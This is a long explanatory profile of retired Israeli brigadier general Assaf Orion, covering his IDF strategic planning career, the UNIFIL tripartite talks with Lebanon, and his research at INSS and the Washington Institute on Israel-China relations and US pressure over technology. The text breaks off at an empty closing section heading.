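# Assaf Orion: From Israeli Military Planning to Research on Israel and China

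## Who is Assaf Orion, and what did he do in the Israeli military?

Assaf Orion is a retired brigadier general of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) who now writes on Israeli strategy, Lebanon and Israel's relations with China. From 2010 to 2015 he headed the Strategic Division of the IDF General Staff, which handles strategy, policy planning and military diplomacy. Since then he has worked mainly at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv. People read him partly because he helped to run some of the arrangements he now criticizes, and his editors at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a US research organization, mention this experience when they introduce his articles. In *All Policy Analysis by Assaf Orion*, the institute's list of his articles, they introduce a 2025 article on Gaza as the work of the army's former head of strategic planning,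 and a 2024 article on Lebanon as the work of the former head of an Israeli delegation that met Lebanese officers.

### Two decades in intelligence

Orion spent more than two decades in command and intelligence posts in Israeli military intelligence and in Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, before moving into planning, according to *Assaf Orion*, INSS's biography of him. He worked in signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic emissions), open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as newspapers and broadcasts, and cooperation with foreign services. INSS counts 32 years of service up to 2015, so he must have enlisted around 1983. The biography gives no dates or unit commands for his intelligence years. That is unsurprising for an officer of Unit 8200, but it means he can't be credited with any particular operation or assessment on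 this evidence.

While serving, he earned a BA in Arabic language and literature and Middle Eastern history from Tel Aviv University in 1992, took a senior course for Israel's intelligence agencies in 1994, and earned a master's degree in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School in 2000. He concentrated on national security, negotiations and conflict resolution at Harvard, according to *The Strategic Objectives of “Operation Protective Edge” with Brigadier General Assaf Orion*, a notice from JINSA, a Washington group that promotes US-Israeli military ties. He then took the IDF's advanced course on operational art, meaning the design of whole campaigns, in 2002, and a British course for intelligence directors in 2005.

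### The Strategic Division

The Planning Directorate, where Orion spent the rest of his career, is the branch of the General Staff that works out what forces the army should build and how it should plan its campaigns. It also serves as a planning body for the Ministry of Defense. In 2006 the army folded its External Relations Directorate into it, so the planners took on foreign ties as well. That helps to explain the mixed brief of the Strategic Division, whose head in Orion's time answered both for strategy and policy and for the army's dealings with foreign militaries and peacekeepers. (In 2020 the army moved the division to a new directorate concerned chiefly with Iran. It closed that directorate in 2025 and merged it back into Planning.)

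Orion arrived the year the two were joined. According to JINSA, he headed two strategic planning departments and the IDF's liaison unit from 2006. In these posts he dealt with the US defense establishment, the Egyptian and Jordanian armed forces, and four international missions around Israel's borders: the UN force in Lebanon, the UN observers on the Golan Heights, the UN's older truce supervision body, and the multinational force in Sinai. As head of the division, he also led staff talks with the Pentagon and other Western militaries, took part in the US-Israel security dialogue, and represented the army in talks with the Palestinian Authority, according to a Washington Institute press release (2018).

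Combining planning with negotiation seems to have been mostly a feature of Orion's post. The Belfer Center's *Oren Setter*, a profile of another former head of the division, describes much the same work. Setter shaped the military's strategy and policy and represented it in negotiations over the maritime border with Lebanon.

Staff dialogues like these leave little public trace, and the best account of Orion in a negotiation describes one where he never got to speak. On Saturday, January 21, 2012, Israeli and Palestinian negotiators met in Jordan, and Yitzhak Molcho, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's envoy, brought Orion to present Israel's position on security arrangements in detail. The Forward's *Israeli, Palestinian Officials Clash in Jordan Meeting*, a version of a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, says that the chief Palestinian negotiator, Saeb Erekat, suspected an ambush.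 Erekat would not let Orion read out even a summary, though he offered to accept the document in writing. He said he had no mandate to discuss security until Israel submitted detailed positions on borders and security. Molcho retorted that Erekat should leave and send someone who had a mandate. After a few minutes the two sides changed the subject.

The dispute was about the order of the talks. The Palestinians had set a deadline of January 26 for Israel's position on borders, but Israel had promised one only by the end of March. When an officer arrived with a security plan five days before the deadline, Erekat saw it as a way to avoid the question of borders. In *Palestinians Refused to Negotiate with IDF Officer over Security Arrangements*, a report for the newspaper Maariv, Bordenstein (2012) gave the same account and added that the Palestinians wanted to talk about borders and less about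 security. Both reports rely on Israeli officials, so the motives they attribute to the Palestinian side should be treated with some caution, but they agree that Erekat kept Orion from presenting.

On July 23, 2014, about two weeks into that summer's war in Gaza, Orion, as head of the division, briefed the leaders of JINSA, a pro-Israel American group, on Israel's strategic objectives in the operation. The public notice gives the subject of the briefing but not its content.

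### The tripartite talks

The record of his work is fullest on Lebanon. The UN Security Council sent a peacekeeping force, the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), to the south of the country in 1978. In the summer of 2006 Israel fought a 34-day war with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed movement. The Security Council set the terms for ending the war in Resolution 1701, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw and for the area between the border and the Litani River, some 29 kilometers to the north, to hold no armed forces except UNIFIL and the Lebanese army. The Council also enlarged UNIFIL. In late November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Lebanon faces security vacuum as UNIFIL withdrawal looms* reported that the force's 7,500 peacekeepers would begin leaving on January 1, 2027, the day after their final mandate ends.

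Israel and the United States had wanted a force with the power to find and remove Hezbollah's weapons in southern Lebanon. According to a 2017 study of the border talks by the Century Foundation, a US research organization, UNIFIL, the UN force there, could only help the Lebanese government do this. UNIFIL passed reports of Hezbollah activity to the Lebanese army, which had its own working relationship with Hezbollah, and the army did the searching. Nearly all of Orion's later complaints concern this reliance on the Lebanese army.

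Resolution 1701 did not require the talks. Two days after the ceasefire, Israeli and Lebanese officers met under UNIFIL's chairmanship to coordinate the Israeli withdrawal. They continued to meet every month or two at a UN position near Naqoura, on the Lebanese coast. That December, according to UNIFIL, the three parties agreed on a standing arrangement for liaison between meetings. Orion was a member of the Israeli delegation and later led it until 2015.

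Participants described the room to the Century Foundation. The tables formed a square, with the UNIFIL commander on one side, his political officers opposite him, and the two delegations facing each other. Everybody spoke English. The Israelis usually addressed the Lebanese, while the Lebanese addressed the UN commander, perhaps to keep up the pretense that the talks were indirect. The two sides did not shake hands or mix at lunch. Yet neither delegation walked out in more than a hundred meetings. UNIFIL's *Major-General Beary chairs 100th tripartite meeting with LAF and IDF officials* called them the only forum where Lebanese and Israeli representatives met. Hezbollah had no seat, but Abdul Rahman Chehaitli, the general who led the Lebanese side until 2014, said he telephoned Hezbollah and the other Lebanese factions before and after every meeting.

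The forum succeeded in keeping a shooting from becoming a war. On August 3, 2010, Israeli soldiers began cutting down trees along the Blue Line, the UN's line of Israeli withdrawal that serves as the border. Lebanese soldiers opened fire, killing one Israeli, and Israeli return fire killed two Lebanese personnel and a journalist. Both armies then held off for 28 hours, met near Naqoura, and accepted a UN ruling that the trees stood on the Israeli side. The UN (2011) reported that the officers met again in June 2011, after border protests in which about 12 people reportedly died.

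In UNIFIL's *Tripartite Meeting held on 4 December 2013* (2013), the force commander, Paolo Serra, praised the calm along the line between Israel and Lebanon. Eleven days later, a Lebanese soldier shot and killed an Israeli soldier across it. Serra met both delegations the next day, and in UNIFIL's *Extraordinary Tripartite Meeting held on 16 December 2013* (2013) he gave the preliminary finding that the Lebanese soldier had acted alone and against orders. UNIFIL did not list the Israeli officers present, but Orion headed the Israeli delegation in those years.

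Each case involved a factual question that soldiers could answer, such as whose trees they were or who had given the orders, and neither side wanted a war. The Century Foundation credits that reluctance more than the forum. This seems right, since such a forum lets two armies de-escalate once they have decided to.

The forum could not settle anything that required a political decision. Israel holds all of Ghajar, a village divided by the Blue Line, but had agreed in principle to leave the northern half. In 2012 officers from both armies worked out a 27-point plan for doing so. Lebanese leaders accepted it in principle, according to participants, and the Israeli government never answered its military. The January meeting in Jordan had run into a similar problem. Security officers were ready to discuss arrangements, but these depended on a political decision nobody had made. Marking the Blue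 Line on the ground was also slow. By the summer of 2017 UNIFIL had placed markers at 268 points, just over half of those it needed on a line 120 kilometers long. The forum also could not agree on a permanent ceasefire, as UNIFIL's commander reminded the delegations in November 2017 in remarks published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service.

### What Orion says went wrong after 2006

Orion (2024) wrote *Back to the Future in Lebanon* a week into a new ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. He described what he had seen in the talks, which he had left nine years earlier, and used the years after 2006 to argue that the wording of such agreements matters less than whether anyone carries them out.

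According to Orion, the IDF gave UNIFIL the locations of Hezbollah sites and expected it to inspect them. UNIFIL passed the information to the Lebanese army, which usually replied that it had inspected the place "without findings" or that the site now belonged to the army. When soldiers did go in, Hezbollah had already had time to clear out. The army returned weapons it had seized, according to Israeli intelligence. UNIFIL and Lebanese intelligence personnel also regularly passed the Israeli information to Hezbollah, he writes, and Israel responded by sharing less of it.

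At the meetings in Naqoura, the Lebanese delegation said that men behaving suspiciously near the border were army intelligence officers in civilian clothes. It described members of Hezbollah's elite Radwan Force who filmed the frontier with professional cameras as "photojournalists" or "bird watchers", and those with assault rifles as hunters. Orion says Israeli intelligence repeatedly disproved the story about the plainclothes officers. Chehaitli, who like Orion had a stake in his version, remembers the meetings quite differently. "We don't lie, and they don't lie," he told the Century Foundation.

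Orion attributes much of the peacekeepers' restraint to fear. In the summer of 2007, a car bomb killed six peacekeepers of the Spanish battalion near al-Khiam, and the battalion sharply cut back its activity. France sent surveillance drones to UNIFIL, but Hezbollah called them a red line, and France took them home without flying them in Lebanon. The list of places peacekeepers could not enter grew, on the grounds that the places were private property, the roads were too narrow, or the locals were too angry.

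His most specific example is the night of September 3, 2010, when a Hezbollah arms depot exploded in the village of Shahabia. Orion spoke through the night with the UNIFIL commander, who assured him that he was at the site. Meanwhile, Orion was watching live IDF drone video with a US defense official. It showed Hezbollah cordoning off the area and removing what were probably rockets. By morning, trucks had carried them to a mosque in Nabatiyah, north of the Litani. UNIFIL reached the site weeks later and found only signs of a thorough cleanup.

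Much of this account rests on Israeli intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and Orion was a party to the dispute. He also says little about the agenda items concerning Israel's conduct. UNIFIL's own notices list air and ground violations and the withdrawal from northern Ghajar as regular business. The Lebanese Army's *Tripartite meeting in Ras el Naqoura* (2016), a statement on a meeting held after Orion's time, describes the Lebanese delegation dwelling on Israeli trespasses by air, land and sea. The 2024 article does not mention Ghajar, and it mentions Israeli overflights only as Hezbollah's pretext for firing mortars.

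Later evidence probably supports Orion, though, on the central factual question of whether Hezbollah was arming itself inside UNIFIL's zone. The Century Foundation reported in 2017 that Israel had never published evidence of Hezbollah rearming there, and that many officials and diplomats believed the group kept its important weapons elsewhere. By December 2024 Orion could point to thousands of military assets that Israel had destroyed during a year of fighting, many at sites UNIFIL had not been able to monitor. The count comes from Israel, but if it is even roughly right, those officials and diplomats were wrong about where Hezbollah kept its weapons.

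Orion also never dismissed UNIFIL entirely. Mosaic's *The Failures of UN Peacekeepers in Lebanon* (2016) reports that he credited the force with preventing minor clashes between the two armies that could start a war, but faulted it for doing little to restrain Hezbollah and other armed groups. He made this argument in a 2016 article titled "Strong Force, Weak Mandate", which Daily Alert excerpted. The Century Foundation reached a similar verdict. His later proposals for Lebanon start from the same complaint.

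### When he left the army

Sources differ by about a year on when Orion left the IDF and joined INSS. INSS says he joined in 2015 after 32 years of service, and an older biography, *Assaf Orion*, narrows this to late 2015. The Washington Institute's 2018 press release says he retired from the IDF in 2016 and then joined INSS, and its profile of him, also titled *Assaf Orion*, gives the same retirement date. Neither institution explains the difference. INSS should know when its own researcher joined, and Orion himself says his part in the tripartite talks ended in 2015, so that is the safer year for the end of his work in the division, though the date of his formal retirement remains unsettled.

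## What posts has he held since leaving the army?

Orion has been a senior research fellow at INSS since late 2015. His entry in INSS's *China-Israel relations Archives*, a web page listing the institute's China researchers, is dated October 8, 2015, another reason to prefer INSS's dating to the Washington Institute's. At INSS he has run a program on boycotts of Israel, an international research group, and the work on China. Since 2018 he has also held two fellowships at the Washington Institute, and in October 2023 the army called him back as a reservist.

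### A research institute close to the army

INSS grew out of Israel's failure to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria on October 6, 1973. Tel Aviv University came to think that one cause of the failure might have been the lack of any outside body to question the assumptions behind government policy. According to INSS's own history, the university picked Aharon Yariv, a former head of military intelligence, to build such a body, and he insisted that it be completely independent. It opened in 1978 as the Center for Strategic Studies and became the Jaffee Center in 1983, after a pledge from a Californian donor. By 2006 it badly needed money. Frank Lowy, a businessman who had already founded a think tank in Australia, put in new capital, became chairman and gave the institute its present name. It is now an "external institute" of the university, on campus but with its own board and finances.

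INSS says that gifts from individuals, companies and foundations make up most of its budget. Business and public figures who pay at least $10,000 a year can join its Partners' Forum, which offers regular security briefings, according to INSS's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Hewlett Foundation, a large American donor, has paid for a project to train Israeli experts in arms control. The annual report doesn't list donors or the size of their gifts, so outsiders can't tell from it how much INSS depends on any one of them.

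INSS presents this private money as the guarantee of its independence. That is fair with regard to its budget, but its people move between the institute and the defense establishment. Two of its last three directors, Amos Yadlin and Tamir Hayman, had headed military intelligence. Before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the army's chief of staff asked Hayman to act as "shadow commander" of military intelligence during the operation. That same year, a directorate in the defense establishment chose INSS to help redesign the directorate's role and structure. INSS does not name the directorate or say whether it paid for the work. Israel Noticias, a Spanish-language news site, reported in 2022 that INSS's position papers regularly went to senior officials in the defense and foreign ministries and the National Security Council.

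After Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, the army and the Ministry of Defense asked INSS to draft proposals for the war cabinet, according to INSS's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). The institute set up nine task forces, on subjects that included the overall strategy of the war and the government of Gaza after it. The army's strategic planning staff called Orion up on the first day of the war, returning him to the field he had once headed. INSS doesn't say what he worked on or for how long, but his service during the war is relevant to what he has published about it.

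INSS's claims about its own influence deserve some skepticism because they appear in reports that also ask readers for donations. For example, it says the war cabinet approved its plan for a regional coalition against Iran and its allies, but concedes that nobody has made formal progress toward forming one.

INSS is close to the army but does not necessarily agree with the government. In its 2025 report, the institute promotes a Palestinian entity with limited sovereignty and disputes that Israel can be secure only by holding and settling territory. Orion published an article in June 2025 titled "Israel's Dangerous Escalation in Gaza".

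### Boycotts and the international research group

The first program Orion is known to have headed at INSS dealt with BDS, the Palestinian-led campaign for boycotts, divestment and sanctions against Israel, and with "delegitimization", the usual Israeli term for efforts to deny the state's right to exist. Critics object that the term also covers ordinary criticism of Israeli policy. By January 2018, according to the older INSS biography, he was running both this program and the China program, and taking part in others on Syria and on Israel and the Palestinians.

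He still had both jobs that September. INSS now lists the boycott program among his past posts, without an end date, and covers the subject under the heading "Antisemitism and Delegitimization". It also says he headed its international research group, but gives no dates. Neither of his 2018 biographies mentions the group, so he probably began leading it later.

### From China program to policy center

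INSS set up its Israel-China program in 2016 with money from the Diane and Guilford Glazer Foundation, an American family foundation, according to the center's history on the INSS website. The institute's interest in China may go back slightly further. China's ambassador spoke at its annual China conference on March 3, 2016 (Zhan, 2016, *Remarks by H.E. Ambassador Zhan Yongxin on the Annual China Conference*). The November 2019 conference was the program's fifth, according to INSS's *5th Annual Israel-China Conference* (2019). If INSS held one conference a year, the first was in 2015, but it may have held two in some year.

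Orion wrote about China from the start, but he did not lead the program at first. *China's Middle East Policy* (Orion, Lavi and Ella, 2016), a chapter in the institute's yearly strategic survey, called for Israel to learn more about the country. The schedule that INSS (2017) issued for a conference on June 29, 2017 lists Matan Vilnai, a retired major general and former ambassador to Beijing, as the program's head and Orion as its manager. By the end of January 2018, INSS described Orion as directing it. He therefore took charge in the second half of 2017 or in January 2018, although as manager he may well have already been running the program day to day. *Israel-China Relations* (Orion and Lavi, 2019) collected seven articles by the program's researchers and outside contributors in August 2019. Orion signed its preface as director and called Vilnai the former head.

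The program was founded out of concern that Israel traded more and more with a country it knew little about. In the March 2017 INSS paper *Israel and China*, Vilnai, Orion and Orion's colleague Galia Lavi wrote that ministries and universities had too few experts on modern China, and that the shortage was slowing the growth of economic ties. According to the 2019 preface, Israel would struggle to conduct a useful China policy at all without a "true revolution" in its knowledge. The program's remedy was partly research and partly bringing people together. The contributors to the 2019 collection included serving and former diplomats, academics and members of the security establishment, and Hagai Shagrir, a Foreign Ministry official responsible for Asia, wrote the opening article.

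Shagrir attended again on August 1, 2022, when INSS and the Glazer Foundation turned the program into the Israel-China Policy Center. They meant it to be a national resource for research on relations with China, to improve Israeli policy, and to train people and inform the public, according to INSS's *Launch of the Diane and Guilford Glazer Israel-China Policy Center* (2022). Orion told the guests that Israel had gaps in policy, skills, knowledge and awareness. He described the center's attitude as balanced, "neither dragon slayers nor panda huggers", meaning neither reflexively hostile nor friendly to China.

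At the center's launch party, China's ambassador, Cai Run, hoped that the center would promote cooperation, and Israel's intelligence minister, Elazar Stern, thanked Israel's "Chinese partners". All Israel News' *Israeli military expert* reported that Orion told them the honeymoon between the two countries was over. Stern replied that he hoped Orion was wrong. The exchange was a small sign that Orion was willing to disappoint both a minister and an ambassador whose cooperation the center could use.

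### Who works at the center and what it produces

INSS describes the team as a mix of China scholars and of diplomats and security officials with strong ties to the Israeli government. Orion belongs to the second group, and his INSS biography mentions no training in Chinese. His colleagues supply much of the specialist knowledge. Lavi, the deputy director, is a doctoral student who studies the history of Chinese railways and writes on infrastructure and Chinese policy in the Middle East. Eyal Propper served three terms as a diplomat in China, the last as consul general in Shanghai, and also specialized in arms control. Hiddai Segev, another researcher listed by INSS, wrote a study of Chinese weapons sales for the 2019 collection while still a master's student.

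Many of the center's publications are short papers on current questions. One is a yearly review of trade between Israel and China. INSS published the review for 2024, by Tomer Fadlon, on May 25, 2025. In May and June 2026, the center's subjects included Chinese-made security cameras in Israel, Chinese investment in Middle Eastern solar power, and the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. Orion's China papers since 2024 have covered Beijing's silence about attacks on shipping by Yemen's Houthi movement, China and Taiwan during the war in Gaza, and joint research by Chinese and Iranian academics linked to their countries' defense establishments.

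The center also tries to influence legislation. In 2024 it took part in discussions of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in the Israeli parliament's subcommittee on artificial intelligence and in the parliament's first session on the app that June. It recommended protecting sensitive information on the devices of officials and politicians, preventing data leaks, and dealing with TikTok's effect on Israel's image abroad. INSS says the center played a "crucial role" in shaping Israeli policy on TikTok, but it also says the center pointed out that Israel lagged behind other countries in legislating. The center therefore seems to have done more to start a debate than to change the law. INSS does not say whether Orion himself spoke to the subcommittee.

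The Glazer Foundation has funded this work throughout. The announcement of the new center did not include a sum. For comparison, RAND (2023), the American research organization, received $500,000 from the foundation toward a chair in Israel policy. *Israel Sino Relations through the Prism of Advocacy Groups*, a Durham University paper critical of the foundation, lists the Glazer Fund among pro-Israel organizations and donors that aim to improve Israel's image in China by changing how Chinese academics discuss the Middle East.

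That criticism concerns work on opinion inside China and doesn't automatically apply to the center in Tel Aviv, which mainly addresses Israelis. INSS publications also carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' alone. There is no public evidence that the foundation dictates Orion's conclusions. But his work on China, in Washington as well as Tel Aviv, depends heavily on one donor with a strong commitment to Israel.

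### The Washington Institute

On September 6, 2018, the Washington Institute announced that Orion had joined it as a visiting military fellow. The post took him to Washington, according to INSS, but he kept his jobs in Tel Aviv. The Washington Institute says that only US citizens fund it, while INSS accepts gifts from both Israelis and foreigners. INSS primarily addresses Israeli decision-makers, while the Washington Institute studies American interests and policy in the Middle East.

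He later became the institute's Liz and Mony Rueven International Fellow. *Watch the Recording of Our Event on Israel’s Place* (2022) lists him with that title in October 2022. At the event, held by the magazine Mosaic, Orion, the former US official David Feith and two others discussed Israel's position between the United States and China. The institute's profile of him doesn't describe the fellowship's duties, but it looks like a part-time affiliation, since he writes for the institute and contributes to joint analyses while running a center at another institute.

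His profile at the Washington Institute lists six items between April 10 and August 18, 2025, or about one every three weeks. He wrote two alone and four with others, including specialists on Turkey, Russia and Lebanon. Three are about Lebanon, and the others cover Gaza, the war between Israel and Iran, and Israel and Turkey in Syria. None is mainly about China. This suggests that he writes about China mainly for INSS and about Israel's neighbors mainly for the Washington Institute.

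The division isn't strict, since Orion wrote for the Washington Institute in January 2023 on how the new Israeli government should handle China. A note at the end of the article directs readers to the institute's program on great power competition in the region, which is named for the Glazer Foundation. The foundation thus supports both his center in Tel Aviv and the program that covers his China work in Washington.

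### His roles in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, INSS still listed Orion as a senior researcher and director of the Israel-China Policy Center. His INSS page had been updated recently enough to include his November 3 article on a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington.

In Orion (2026), *Israel and Lebanon’s Hesitant Steps on the Long Road to Peace*, published on August 12, the Washington Institute calls him its Rueven International Fellow and "a senior research fellow at INSS" but does not mention the center. The omission probably reflects the article's subject rather than a change of job, since INSS gives him both titles and did so three months later. His Washington Institute profile is less reliable, because it still lists him as head of the boycott program, in wording repeated from the 2018 press release.

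His work at INSS also extends beyond the center. Recordings that INSS posted from its national security conference in July 2026 include a talk by Orion on where Israel could turn if it lost American support and a session on Iran's nuclear program with two of the institute's Iran specialists, Sima Shine and Danny Citrinowicz.

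## What has he argued about China, the United States and Israeli technology?

Orion wants Israel to trade with China, keep sensitive technology out of Chinese hands, and work out with the United States what counts as sensitive. He has held this position since at least 2019, but his view of China has become more negative. In 2019 he described China as a rich and difficult customer that avoided taking sides in the Middle East. By 2024 he was writing that China had effectively aligned itself with Hamas, and in 2025 he counted the papers that its defense universities publish with Iranians.

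### What Israel gains from China and what it risks

In *Challenges to Israel's Policy on China* (2019), a chapter in the collection he edited with Galia Lavi, Orion accepted the Israeli government's main goal of getting as much economic growth out of China as possible. China had capital to invest and a huge market, and it needed help with water, food and medicine, where Israeli companies were strong. Western economies were growing slowly, and Israelis worried about boycotts in Europe, though he noted that these had done little damage so far.

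Israel's gains from trade with China were smaller than they looked. The two countries traded $15.67 billion of goods in 2018, but Israel's exports made up only $4.7 billion of that. About half of those exports were electronic components, a field that Intel, the American chipmaker, largely dominated. Other Israeli manufacturers complained that they struggled to enter the Chinese market and get their money out of China.

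Orion expected almost nothing from China politically. China usually voted against Israel in international bodies, and the two governments kept their trade in what he called an "economic bubble", separate from their disagreements. When they upgraded relations in 2017, they called the result an "innovative comprehensive partnership" and left out the word "strategic", which China uses freely with other countries. Orion thought the bubble made some sense but meant giving up on anything China might do for the region's stability, such as building infrastructure for the Palestinians.

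Some of the risks he listed face anyone who does business with China: industrial espionage, intellectual property violations, Communist Party influence over nominally private firms, and economic pressure for political ends. Others were specific to Israel. China's rival India is a major buyer of Israeli weapons, and during a border crisis in 2017 the Chinese asked whether a country that armed India was really a friend. In 2006, Hezbollah fired a Chinese C-802 missile at an Israeli warship. Orion also expected China to sell better weapons in the Middle East. China, unlike the United States, has never promised to keep Israel's forces ahead of its neighbors', and Chinese drones would compete with Israel's own.

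He mostly proposed administrative changes. The government's most recent main resolution on China dated from June 2014, and its resolutions did not mention risk. He wanted a permanent body across the ministries, perhaps under the director general of the Prime Minister's Office, to set realistic goals and keep revising them. He also wanted a mechanism to screen foreign investment in strategic assets. Both would need specialists, and Israel had fewer than five professors of modern China. He also proposed a "Strategic Alliance for Innovation" with Washington. The chapter mainly describes how to make policy, and does not list the technologies or companies that Israel should refuse to sell to China.

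### The quarrels with Washington

Two arms deals explain much of Orion's caution. He recounted the history in *Watch the Recording of Our Event on Israel's Place* (Orion, Feith and colleagues, 2022), the transcript of Mosaic's debate about an essay he had just published there. After 1979 the United States encouraged Israel to sell weapons to China, to strengthen it against the Soviet Union. American attitudes had changed by the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, and Israel was slow to notice. In 2000 it had to cancel a large contract to sell China Phalcon early-warning aircraft. In 2005 a second dispute, over Harpy attack drones that Israel had already sold to China, ended the careers of several senior Defense Ministry officials.

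Israel passed a law on defense exports in 2007 and set up a directorate to enforce it. In 2019 Orion wrote that arms sales to China had all but stopped and that strict limits applied to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In 2022 he said that Israel had ended exports of both arms and dual-use technology to China. The two statements differ slightly on dual-use technology, which is harder to police than arms. He also described a recent case in which veterans of Israel's military or defense industries tried to covertly sell loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike) to China. The Israeli censor kept the buyer's name out of the press for half a year.

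The newer quarrels are about civilian business. From the first Trump administration onward, according to Orion, American officials pressed Israel on three matters:

- **Haifa port.** A Chinese company won a contract in 2015 to run a container terminal there for 25 years, and opened it in September 2021. Critics feared a foothold for the Chinese navy. Orion replied that the contract allowed nothing of the kind, that Israel considered the risk controlled, and that US Navy ships had called at Haifa three times since the opening.
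- **5G networks.** Washington wanted Chinese equipment kept out. Orion called this knocking on an open door, since Israel had no Chinese components in its 3G or 4G networks either.
- **Investment screening.** Washington wanted an equivalent of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases on security grounds. Israel set up a substitute that, Orion conceded, "didn't look too impressive".

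His larger objection was that these demands did not fit the problem. He argued that protecting American and Israeli technology should start with looking at how China acquires technology, and he counted 31 or 32 methods, of which investment is only one. Screening investments alone, he said, is like putting up a roadblock with no fence on either side, so that people walk over the hills. He said joint research, universities and small early investments in start-ups also needed attention.

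### The 2022 essay in Mosaic

Orion wrote the essay in response to American articles that, in his view, were "shouting" that Israel was falling into China's orbit and had to choose. According to a summary by Tikvah, the foundation behind Mosaic, he replied that Israel's ties with China were already loosening and that Israel would not be on China's side in a new cold war.

Orion thought the articles treated thirty years of relations between Israel and China as a single trend. They started with trade of $50 million in 1992 and ended with $15 billion or $20 billion, an increase that would make almost any relationship look close. He divided those years into periods. The arms trade had ended by 2007, and about a decade and a half of enthusiasm followed. It peaked in 2017, when Netanyahu spoke of a marriage made in heaven. That same year, the Trump administration's security strategy made competition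 with China, particularly in technology, its central concern. Few Israelis noticed at first, but Orion argued that the trend had reversed by 2019 or 2020.

His evidence was mostly numerical. Chinese investment in Israel had peaked in 2018 or 2019, and the number of deals had dropped. In 2019, 66 percent of Israelis had a favorable opinion of China and 26 percent an unfavorable one; by 2022 the figures were 48 and 46 percent. Since 2020 Chinese companies had bid for fewer infrastructure projects and won fewer, losing bids for a desalination plant, a power plant and two lines of the Tel Aviv light rail. China accounted for about 11 percent of Israel's trade. Exports of goods to China had been flat for years, and in 2020 Israel sold it only about $170 million in services, compared with roughly $17 billion to the United States.

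Orion also argued that Americans who wait for Israel to denounce China in public will miss most of what it does. As an example of how Israel refuses a request, he described the case of Li Ka-shing, a Hong Kong investor who had regained shares in an Israeli mobile operator in 2019. Li asked the communications ministry to approve his company's control of the operator. The ministry never answered, and the company decided to sell.

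Later figures support Orion on investment. Fadlon and Ben Tzur (2026), in *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel*, found a sharp and sustained fall since 2020 in both the amount invested and the number of transactions. But this does not show that less technology is leaving Israel, because investment is only one of the more than thirty ways Orion says China has of acquiring it. His figures make a good case that Israel was not becoming dependent on China, but they are much weaker evidence about technology leaks, which worried Washington more.

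Orion also argued that Israel did not have to choose between the United States and China. It had long ago chosen one as its strategic ally and the other as an important economic partner, he said, and nobody chooses between "their family and their grocer". He wanted fewer prohibitions and more joint work from Washington. He therefore welcomed the declaration that President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Yair Lapid issued in July 2022, which set up a high-level dialogue on technology. It covered quantum computing, AI, pandemics and climate, and had a clause on "trusted technology ecosystems" that he read as being about China without naming it.

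### What Abrams and Feith objected to

Elliott Abrams, a veteran American diplomat who chaired Tikvah, accepted that Israeli policy had changed but thought Orion had left out the reason, American pressure. Abrams said that as late as 2018 a law firm was advising Israelis to incorporate at home rather than in the United States, where controls on dealings with China were stricter. He asked whether Israel would have changed its policy if Washington had told it that its dealings with China were its own business. He also rejected American failings as an excuse. Israel had about a thousand Chinese students and two Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-sponsored teaching centers, and he said it could deal with them before the United States dealt with its own.

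Orion conceded that American pressure was "probably among the catalysts" and that some Israeli technology had surely helped China. But he said this should be seen in proportion, since the United States had 400,000 Chinese students and American money and technology had done more than anyone else's to build Chinese power. He also thought that hostile articles damaged Israel's standing with the American public, whatever effect they had on its government.

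This doesn't refute Abrams's main point. If pressure helped cause the change, the alarmed articles were out of date partly because the alarm had worked, and the trend might not continue once the alarm faded. Orion said that investment could have fallen for Chinese reasons, Israeli reasons or others, so his figures don't show whether pressure contributed.

David Feith, a former State Department official responsible for East Asia, was more troubled by Israel's attitude. He noted that Orion's essay three times described Washington as panicking. In 2021 the outgoing head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had said publicly that China was not Israel's enemy and that he did not understand what the Americans wanted from it. Meanwhile, the heads of Britain's intelligence services were giving speeches about the Chinese threat. Feith asked whether Israel and the United States differed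 over details or over the threat itself.

He also made a technical argument, probably the most important in the debate. Western governments have long licensed companies to sell a product abroad if they can verify that the buyer will use it for civilian purposes. But China's policy of "military-civil fusion" requires civilian firms to share what they have with the armed forces, so such a check means little. Feith added that the controls Israel tightened after the arms disputes used an old definition of dual-use technology, a problem Orion had already raised.

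Orion replied to the question about attitude that Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had called China a threat, and that its opinion outranks Mossad's on domestic matters. He admitted that Israelis do not feel the way Americans do about China. China is a security risk for Israel, but Iran is its top concern. He proposed that the American commands for the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific talk to Israel about China and Iran together, because weapons technology connected the two countries. He also complained that Washington trusted Australia with nuclear submarine propulsion even though China had penetrated Australian politics far more deeply than Israel's.

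### After October 2023

The Gaza war strained the economic bubble. In his January 10, 2024 article *China and the Houthis*, Orion asked why Beijing stayed silent about the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. The attacks threatened Chinese ships and hurt Chinese trade, yet China refused to join the international effort to protect navigation there.

*Facing Off*, his paper of June 16, 2024, went further. According to INSS's summary, it said that China had effectively aligned itself with Hamas after the October 7 massacre while Taiwan had clearly sided with Israel, and it asked whether Israel should now change its policy toward each. Five years earlier, Orion had somewhat admired China's ability to stay friends with sworn enemies by not taking sides. Once he no longer believed China was neutral, it became harder to argue for keeping politics out of trade.

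By December 2024 he was treating China as part of a larger group. In *Two "Axes" Converging in Iran*, he argued that Iran linked two coalitions, its own network of allied militias and a Eurasian group with China, Russia and North Korea. China mattered in this argument largely for what it gave Iran. The Washington Institute's summary of the article calls for more partnerships and a comprehensive counterstrategy, with special efforts against Tehran.

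Orion examined relations between China and Iran in INSS's *Strategic Partnership Ltd* (2021), after the two countries signed a partnership agreement that March. China's reported pledge to invest $400 billion in Iran drew headlines, but the investment has yet to materialize. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, China offered Iran little beyond verbal support. Orion therefore looked for less visible cooperation between them.

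### Seven Sons and Mullahs

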